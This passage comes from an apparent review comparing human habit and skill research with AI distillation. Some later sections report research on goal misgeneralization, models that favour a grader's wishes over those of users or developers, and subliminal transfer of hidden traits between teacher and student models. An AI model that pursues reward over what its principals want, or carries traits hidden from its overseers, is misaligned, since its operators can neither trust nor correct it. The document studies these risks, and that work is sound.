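Since r is now 0, the value after n presses is $0.9^n$. It is 0.53 after six presses and falls below one half on the seventh, to 0.48.

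In the real task the rat has to press the lever and then go to a food tray. A caching system learns the value of pressing from the stored value of the next action, so the bad news has to travel back one step at a time. If both actions start at 1, the value of pressing after n trials is

$$0.9^n + 0.1\,n\,(0.9)^{n-1},$$

which takes 17 trials to fall below one half. During the test itself the rats receive no food at all, so the cached value also falls in rats that still like the pellets. This is why experimenters compare the two groups instead of waiting to see whether pressing declines.

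Caching takes little computation, because the animal only has to look up a stored number. Planning takes more time and memory, and Daw and colleagues assume that each further step adds some error. But planning makes better use of limited experience, since one new fact immediately affects the value of every action that leads to it. They propose that the brain follows whichever method is more certain. In their simulations, planning is more certain early in training. After long training, the cached value is more certain for the lever press, while planning is still more certain for going to the tray, which is only one step from the food.

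The theory also explains why rats that learn two actions for two different foods stay goal-directed even after long training. Their experience is spread over more situations, so the cached values remain uncertain for longer. Brain lesions support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation despite long training, whereas damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Daw and colleagues tried to explain this general pattern, not exact response rates, and they concede that the evidence about the tray is less persuasive than the rest.

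A habit does not seem to erase what the animal knew before. In experiments that Bouton reviews, rats with an established habit became goal-directed again after an unexpected meal of a different food or a move to a different cage. He concludes that a habit suppresses goal-directed behaviour in the setting where the habit formed. These recoveries are hard to reconcile with another recent theory, by Perez and Dickinson, which assumes that the habit replaces the earlier knowledge.

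### Failed attempts to produce habits in people

Psychologists have struggled to create habits in people in the laboratory. The best-known success is a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues. People pressed keys for two snacks, each signalled by its own abstract picture. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the 16 people who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack. Eating it had less effect on the 15 who had trained for three days.

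de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to get such an effect, the last two of them close copies of Tricomi's experiment.

| People | Amount of training compared | What lost its value |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Avoiding a shock to one wrist, after the researchers disconnected the electrode |
| 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Avoiding a noise in one ear, after they removed the earpiece |
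| 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some fictitious coins, after a "stock market crash" |
| 64 | One or three days | A snack the person had just eaten |
| 51 | One or three days | A snack the person had just eaten |

Longer training did not produce stronger habits in any of the experiments. In the first, people cut their responses to the disconnected shock by 74% and their responses to the one still connected by only 2%, and the amount of training made no reliable difference. In the last, the three-day group had pressed 11,407 times on average and the one-day group 2,105 times, yet both reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack to a similar degree. The three-day group did report more often that they pressed without having to remember to.

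These groups were larger than Tricomi's, and in both snack experiments the data favoured no training effect by nearly four to one, which is moderate evidence. De Wit and colleagues also point to differences between the studies that may have mattered. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy and perhaps stressful brain scanner. They were told only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack, so the three-day group had heard this two days before the test and the one-day group on the same day. In the replications, participants were reminded every day.

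Bouton suggests that the participants formed habits, but some feature of the procedure then switched them back to goal-directed behaviour. This is possible, since it happens in rats, but it could explain away any negative result until someone identifies the feature. Researchers can also mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that this can happen when the devaluation does not work well enough, because a person who still somewhat likes the snack has a good reason to keep pressing. In all five experiments, some people kept responding for the devalued outcome, but without an effect of training this is weak evidence of habit.

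### Old responses under time pressure

People may form habits and then correct them before anyone can notice. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues tested this in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019). They had 22 people learn which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar letters, then practise for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the letters. With no time limit, people learned the new arrangement in about 44 trials, hardly more than the 40 they needed after practising the original only briefly, so by this measure the four days of practice had produced no habit.

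The next test controlled how long people had to prepare. They heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The letter appeared 0 to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds, they could only guess. With 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the key that had been correct before the swap. In the first 300 milliseconds after a correct response became possible, this error was 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after brief practice. With more time, most people gave the new response, although they still occasionally gave the old one even after 900 milliseconds.

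Hardwick and colleagues explain this as two responses that become ready at different times. The old response is ready at time $T_A$, and the new one, which usually takes longer, replaces it at $T_B$. Someone who has to act at time t gives the old response if only the old one is ready:

$$P(\text{old response at } t) = P(T_A \le t)\,\big[1 - P(T_B \le t)\big].$$

If the old response is ready by then on 90% of trials and the new one on 40%, the old response appears whenever it is ready and the new one isn't, which is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54% of trials. This model described 17 of the 22 people better than a model without a habit did. After brief practice, the model without a habit was better for 21 of them.

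The experiment changed which response was correct, not how much people wanted the result, so it is closer to the swap of targets and distractors in Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments than to devaluation. It still offers a good explanation for why de Wit and colleagues found no clear effect of longer training when people had plenty of time to respond. It is a weaker explanation for the same finding in four of their tests that showed each signal for a second or less.

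People can usually delay an action until slower thinking has finished, but a student model that answers without written steps cannot. It can still adjust to a new goal in some cases, because it processes the goal and the question in the same pass. But if the adjustment takes several dependent steps, the model may give the answer that suited the old goal.

### When a familiar method hides a better one

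Even when the goal has not changed, a practised method can also keep people from seeing a better one, which is called the *Einstellung effect*. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. To measure 100 units with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, one can fill the largest jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several puzzles with the same solution, people got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and had to measure 20. Most used the practised method again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), although 23 − 3 is enough. People who had not practised usually found the short solution.

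Anderson describes geometry students who solved a series of problems by proving two triangles congruent in order to prove two angles equal. They then tended to use the same method for the opposite angles formed by two crossing lines, which are equal by a basic theorem. In his theory, a beginner applies the theorem because its rule is more specific than the general rule that starts a search for triangles. Practice merges the steps of the longer proof into one rule with many conditions. Neither rule is then more specific than the other, so the student applies the stronger one, which is the one they have just been using. Anderson regards this as a side effect of a sensible process, since a sequence that has worked several times in a row will probably work again.

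This happens to experts too. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet showed strong chess players a position with a familiar way to force checkmate and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a faster one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in that solution. When the researchers altered the position so that the familiar solution no longer worked, comparable players found the shorter one. The first group was also able to find it, but their first idea kept directing their attention without their noticing.

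A devaluation test would not detect this problem, because Luchins's participants used a worse method but still had the right goal. They wanted the right amount of water and would have stopped pouring if the water had become useless.

### Old answers and old skills in AI systems

Language models can make a similar mistake when a problem resembles one that is common in their training data. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that can carry only one of them at a time. If the farmer has only a goat, one trip is enough, but a model that responds to the familiar wording may still describe the series of crossings from the original puzzle.

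Two sets of tests from 2025 measured this kind of error. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues) altered 279 difficult competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about 13 points lower. Some of the loss probably came from the altered problems being harder, but the researchers also saw models apply the old method without checking whether it still fitted. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues) found that changing a single phrase in elementary-school problems could reduce the performance of leading models of the time by 60%. Those models are now far behind the best ones, so the figures show that training can produce the error but don't measure how often it happens today.

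These errors resemble Einstellung more than habit, because the models were still trying to solve a problem but misjudged which one it was. Agents that store what they have learned can come closer to habit. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that keep records, including written skills, from one task to the next. Such an agent may reuse a skill drawn from one success in a situation the skill no longer fits. It may also let a months-old summary override new evidence because it retrieves the summary more readily.

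Suppose a security agent notes that late-night logins on one network come from routine maintenance, and saves a skill that closes those alerts. The company later moves maintenance to the daytime. The skill still closes the late-night alerts, though they could now be about intruders, and each closed alert looks like another success. Checking the current prompt would not help, because the fault is in the stored skill.

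An outdated written skill is easy to fix in principle, because engineers can delete it or attach a date, a source and an expiry condition. But Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that researchers have paid more attention to how agents accumulate and retrieve such records than to how the records are corrected or withdrawn. They identify a risk but do not measure how often agents act on outdated skills.

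### Flexible pursuit of the wrong goal

A system can also adapt well to new circumstances while pursuing a goal its designers did not want. In the standard early example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

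Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The experiment does not show whether the agent had learned the goal of reaching the end of the level or only a well-practised habit of moving right, because both would have earned the same reward in training. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

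A more recent experiment comes closer to separating the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

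A habit in the rat experimenters' sense should not depend on such a belief. If training had only strengthened particular responses, the models would have given those responses regardless of what they had learned about the grader. Their behaviour followed the belief instead, as goal-directed behaviour does. The experiment tested only half of the definition, because it changed what the models believed would earn approval but not whether approval was worth having, as devaluation would. It also examined a single training run.

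*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, explains mathematically why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A simple count makes this plausible. If 10,000 practice attempts are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, the trick can be reinforced at most ten times, while a strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced up to 10,000 times in both cases.

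The prediction fits the behavior of the rats that stayed goal-directed when they had two actions and two foods to learn about. In the theory of Daw and colleagues, this happens because variety leaves the cached values uncertain, while in the count above, variety gives each local trick too little practice.

### Which failure distillation makes likelier

Distillation on a narrow set of questions seems more likely to produce outdated habits than flexible pursuit of the wrong goal. If the purpose behind the teacher's answers stays the same throughout training, a student model that works out which answers serve that purpose gets the same loss as one that has memorized the answers. Their answers differ only when the purpose changes after training.

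Suppose the teacher reads a company's policy before it answers. Under the old policy it recommends blocking a suspicious login, and under a new one it recommends reporting the login and leaving it open. The student sees the policy in its prompt as well, so it could learn to use it. The formula for missing context from the earlier login example gives the price of ignoring the policy:

| Share of training examples with the new policy | Smallest average loss for a student that ignores the policy |
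|---|---|
| 0% | 0 nats |
| 5% | 0.20 nats |
| 50% | 0.69 nats |

If the training data has no examples of the new policy, training doesn't teach the student to use the part of its prompt that states the policy. Engineers can change this by having the amplified system answer the same questions for different purposes. Rats and people cannot choose their training this way, so the comparison with habit makes distillation look less promising than it could be.

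Einstellung is also more likely if the student no longer writes out the steps in which it might have compared two methods. If the teacher always uses the long solution, the student will learn answers that are correct but no better than that solution allows. Later rounds can fix this only if the amplified system sometimes keeps looking for alternatives after it finds an answer that works.

Reward-seeking has a different origin. Plain distillation trains the student to match its teacher rather than please a grader, so reward-seeking is more likely to arise when engineers use reinforcement learning to improve a model before or between rounds of distillation. A teacher that seeks reward will give answers that suit its grader, and the student will copy them. The student is probably more likely to acquire the teacher's aim as well if those answers are varied, since it can match a narrow set without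 that aim. Varying the purposes in training therefore protects well against habits but may make it easier for a student to pick up a general aim from a bad teacher.

Engineers could adapt the devaluation test to look for habits in a model. They would state in the prompt that the old purpose no longer applies, ask familiar questions, and compare the answers with those given after an irrelevant change to the prompt. Hardwick and colleagues' results suggest running the test both with and without written reasoning, because a model may correct itself only when it can reason in writing first. Passing would be good evidence against a habit but much weaker evidence against reward-seeking, because a model that aims to satisfy its grader would probably follow the new instruction if it believed the test was being graded.

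## How training on amplified outputs differs from human practice

Distillation differs from human practice in several ways. One is that engineers control the student model's training questions. Some differences make distillation look better than the human evidence suggests, and others make it look worse.

### Learning from answers without the steps

A person who compiles a skill has carried out every step herself, but a student model may see only questions and final answers. In the experiments on parity and nine-digit multiplication, networks that had the capacity for a task could not learn it from answers alone. This makes distillation less promising, but engineers can often remedy the problem by showing the student the amplified system's record of its sub-questions and then gradually removing it. A student without the record can also replace its steps with a shorter method, as the clock-counting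 networks did, whereas composition can only merge the steps a person took.

Practised people can also return to the slow method when the fast one fails. Whether a distilled model can do so depends on its training. Zhang and Parkes (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, 2023) trained a 582-million-parameter language model to add numbers either fast, by giving the sum immediately, or slowly, by adding the last digit of each number and restating the rest as a problem one digit shorter. A marker at the start of each question told the model which method to use. After training on sums of up to six digits, it carried out the slow step on seven-digit numbers almost perfectly, while its fast answers were still poor.

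The model then generated its own training answers. For a seven-digit addition problem, it simplified the problem by one digit and guessed the rest directly, then simplified further and guessed again. It took the majority of its guesses as the answer. It trained on many of these answers until it could solve seven-digit problems directly, then moved on to eight digits. It had to retain the slow method to start each new round.

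In iterated amplification, the person H or her imitator divides the questions, so the slow method survives even if the student forgets it. But the student may lack a sign that it needs help. A person who gets stuck usually notices and slows down, whereas in Zhang and Parkes's experiment a marker determined which method the model used. Engineers could run both methods on a sample of questions and use the slow one for the kinds of questions where the answers often disagree. If they do this, the prospects are about as good as in the human case, and otherwise they are worse.

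### Saving effort and seeing more examples

According to Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, people try to automate everyday skills within weeks or months to minimize effort. Once such a skill is good enough, they have little reason to improve it. The loss used in distillation does not penalize effort. A direct answer takes the student model the same amount of computation whether it is right or wrong, and training keeps pushing the student towards its teacher even when the student's answers are adequate.

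This is a modest advantage for distillation. The drawback is that engineers decide when a student model must work without its written steps, whereas a person drops a step when she no longer needs it. Engineers may decide too early, as Deng and colleagues did when they removed the steps of multiplication too quickly.

Models have a clearer advantage in the number of examples they can train on. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, first trained a small transformer on 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer and trained on its own answers. Reaching 100 digits this way takes 84 rounds and another 4.2 million examples. A person doing one sum every ten seconds would need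 about 17,000 hours to do all 6.2 million. By comparison, Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, reports that the best students at a Berlin music academy had practised for just over 10,000 hours by the age of 20.

People need far fewer examples than models do. Anderson's programming students improved sharply after one exercise. A model's extra examples partly make up for its slower learning, but they also let engineers cover rare cases that a person might never meet. Each amplified answer takes many calls to the model, so engineers have to choose between more examples and better ones.

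### Experts who resist automaticity

Ericsson argued that the best performers are not the most automatic, though the human evidence so far might suggest they are. In his account, people reach an acceptable level in most everyday skills, such as typing or driving, in less than 50 hours. Their performance then becomes automatic, they lose the ability to adjust it deliberately, and further experience stops helping. He called this "arrested development".

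Ericsson cites evidence that after the first two years on the job, further experience predicts performance only weakly, and that general physicians become less accurate at diagnosing heart sounds and X-rays the longer they have been out of training. He argued that people who keep improving do so through *deliberate practice*. A teacher or coach chooses a task slightly beyond what the learner can do reliably, and the learner works on it with full concentration, gets feedback and tries again. In terms of Fitts's stages, she stays in the first two and keeps the skill under conscious control. An expert who stops practicing this way lets her performance become automatic too early.

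The best-known support comes from a 1993 study in which Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer asked 30 violin students in Berlin how much they had practised alone. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 students in Cleveland. This time the interviewers did not know how good each student was, and the students did not know the study's purpose.

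| Students | Average hours alone by age 18, Berlin | Average hours alone by age 18, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland, the best students had not practised more than the good ones, but both groups had practised far more than the less accomplished students, so practice still mattered. Group membership accounted for 26% of the variation in practice hours, compared with 48% in Berlin. Both studies are small and rely on people's memories of their childhood.

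Macnamara and colleagues combined many studies in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014) and found that deliberate practice explained 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Ericsson and Harwell replied that the analysis had counted many activities that were not deliberate practice, including competitions. When they kept only the studies that met their criteria, the share across all fields rose from 14% to 29%, and to 61% after a correction for unreliable measurement. The standard correction divides the observed share by the product of the two measures' reliabilities, so an increase from 29% to 61% assumes that this product is about one half.

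The critics reply that the definition of deliberate practice has shifted, sometimes requiring a teacher to design the practice and sometimes allowing the performer to do it. Macnamara and Maitra asked their violinists about both kinds and found that hours of teacher-designed practice explained no more of the differences in skill than hours spent practicing alone. This weakens the claim that the teacher's part is essential.

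These percentages measure how far differences in practice account for differences between people, so they don't directly test the idea of arrested development. A method could improve everyone who used it while explaining little about who ends up best. The evidence that routine experience often fails to help is more relevant, but it doesn't prove that automaticity is the reason, because some of those professionals also got poor feedback.

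If Ericsson is right, a single round of distillation looks like everyday skill learning, because the student becomes fast and then stops improving. Further rounds come closer to deliberate practice, because the new student goes back to slow work on harder questions. Zhang and Parkes, for example, added longer sums only once the model had mastered the shorter ones. Engineers can also retrain an automatic model at any time, whereas Ericsson's typist struggles to change how she types. Distillation is therefore more promising than arrested development in people would suggest, as long as the amplified system still outperforms its student. Deliberate practice also depends on good feedback, which is hard to provide when nobody can check the answers.

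### Traits that the data do not appear to contain

A student model can also learn things that seem to be absent from its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and train a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names cats much more often than it did before training.

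Human practice offers no obvious parallel. Nobody comes to love cats by copying a cat lover's arithmetic. The explanation that Cloud and colleagues gave depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Suppose that learning to love cats changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let the matrix J describe how the answers to number questions change when the parameters change, so that the teacher's answers now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. With a squared-error loss, one small training step of size η towards the teacher's answers changes the student's parameters by

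$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at a right angle to it, whatever the questions are about. The argument fails if the two models start from different parameters, because the same change can then have different effects in each. It also doesn't predict how far the student moves or which of the teacher's traits it picks up.

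Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one test, the open model Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. With the standard opening instruction removed from the prompt, it named wolves in only 12.9%. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole network instead.

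However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained every parameter of a small model, Pythia-160M, and the preference still transferred. It also transferred between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs, so a shared starting point is not necessary, though it made the effect much larger. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any comparison student did, with a median increase among these of 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the training data differed, 19% of students did so, with a median increase among these of 0.8 points.

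Part of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random in the proportions the teacher favoured. In the Pythia family of models, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference, but in the OLMo family they passed on only 5% to 36%. According to the review of this work in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers traced most of the effect to rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers.

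Starting the student and teacher from different models may give less protection in on-policy training. Tang and colleagues trained student models to match the teacher's next-word probabilities on ordinary text that the students wrote. Students of unrelated teachers did not consistently acquire less of the preference than students of related ones. The text mentioned no animals, but the teacher's probabilities included animal names. Leaving those names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not always end it.

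Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, often in small models. Still, they suggest that distillation is less promising than human practice, because a student in iterated amplification usually starts as a copy of the model that helped teach it. If that model has an unwanted trait, engineers cannot rely on reading the training answers to keep the trait out of the student.

### What ten rounds do to an ability

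Human practice changes one continuing person, but iterated amplification passes abilities from one model to the next. If every round keeps a share r of an ability, the share left after n rounds is $r^n$. Keeping 95% per round leaves

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60,$$

or 60% after ten rounds and 36% after twenty. To have 90% left after ten rounds, each round would have to keep about 99%.

This calculation assumes that nothing restores what a round has lost. Suppose instead that each round loses a share l of what the model can do but also recovers a share g of what is missing. The ability then settles at

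$$a^* = \frac{g}{g + l}.$$

If each round of training loses 5% of the model's correct answers and fixes 20% of its wrong ones, accuracy levels off at 80%, however many rounds follow. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes in later rounds. If the loss started at 5% and doubled each round, and no wrong answers were fixed, 41% of the original correct answers would be left after four rounds.

Zhang and Parkes observed the second pattern and called it *error avalanching*. Without checks, a few wrong sums in one round's training data led to more in the next, and performance broke down within a few rounds. They then had the model solve several equivalent versions of each problem and discarded answers that disagreed. With these checks, the model completed 22 rounds and could add 29-digit numbers with at least 98% accuracy. If it had lost 5% of its accuracy in each round, it would have ended at about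 32%. Errors still accumulated eventually and ended the run.

Lee and colleagues' models needed no checks for addition, but they failed at multiplication and at finding paths through mazes until majority voting or a filter on answer length removed enough mistakes. The researchers also kept the original correct examples in every round's training data. An amplified system working on unanswered questions would not have such examples.

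Voting helps more with random mistakes than with errors that every attempt shares. If a round loses four points to random mistakes and one to a shared misunderstanding, voting can remove most of the four, and about 90% of the ability remains after ten rounds. If the proportions are reversed, only about 66% remains. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote answers fell to 35% over five rounds of self-training on reasoning problems. Shared errors caused only part of this decline, because the problems were also getting harder.

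Other recent experiments are more encouraging, at least over a few rounds. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the answers a model produced for its own training became more accurate over three rounds. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a small Llama model scored 58.6%, 61.2%, 62.1% and 61.0% over four rounds of distillation on mathematics problems, compared with 55.5% after ordinary training. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. However, *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that gains from several self-training methods stall or reverse over many rounds.

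*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows theoretically that a round of training on a model's own output cannot improve its estimate of the true data without fresh information from that data. Amplification is meant to get around this limit by improving the answers before the student model is trained on them, but it can't supply missing facts without tools or people to provide them.

Unwanted traits may also fade over rounds. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls through ten rounds of training on numbers, starting each round from a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three such chains, the models mentioned owls in 100% of answers at the start, 56% after the first round and 21% after the tenth. After the first round, the share kept per round rose from about 86% in the early rounds to 93% in the later ones. A constant rate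 of 86% would have left 14% at the end, so assuming a constant rate overstates the loss. The researchers chose two of the three chains because more of their data passed the filter, so other chains might fade faster.

The trait also became harder to detect from behaviour alone. Without the opening instruction in the prompt, the last models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their internal activity still shifted in the direction of the original teachers' preference. When Vo and colleagues added this shift to an untrained copy, the copy began to mention owls even without the instruction.

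Traits grow stronger more easily if training continues from the previous model. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy and superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When every round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same. In one set of 270 runs on documents, the trait grew markedly stronger in only 12, and growth usually came with less coherent writing. But when they kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's, some traits grew reliably. Restarting each round from the original model therefore seems a sensible precaution, but the new training data must then contain everything the student should keep from earlier rounds.

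### The differences side by side

| Difference from human practice | Prospects for distillation, compared with the human case | What the direction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The student may see only answers, not steps | Worse | Whether engineers show the steps and remove them gradually |
| The student may lose the slow method or not know when to use it | Worse, or about the same | Whether training keeps both methods and engineers test where they disagree |
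| Training has no motive to save effort | Slightly better | Whether engineers remove written steps too early |
| The student can see far more examples | Better | Whether the examples cover rare cases |
| Experts resist automaticity in order to keep improving | Better | Whether later rounds bring harder questions and a teacher that still outperforms the student |
| The student can pick up traits that its data do not appear to contain | Worse | How closely teacher and student are related, and the form of training |
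| Losses can accumulate from round to round | Worse | Whether checks catch errors that all attempts share |
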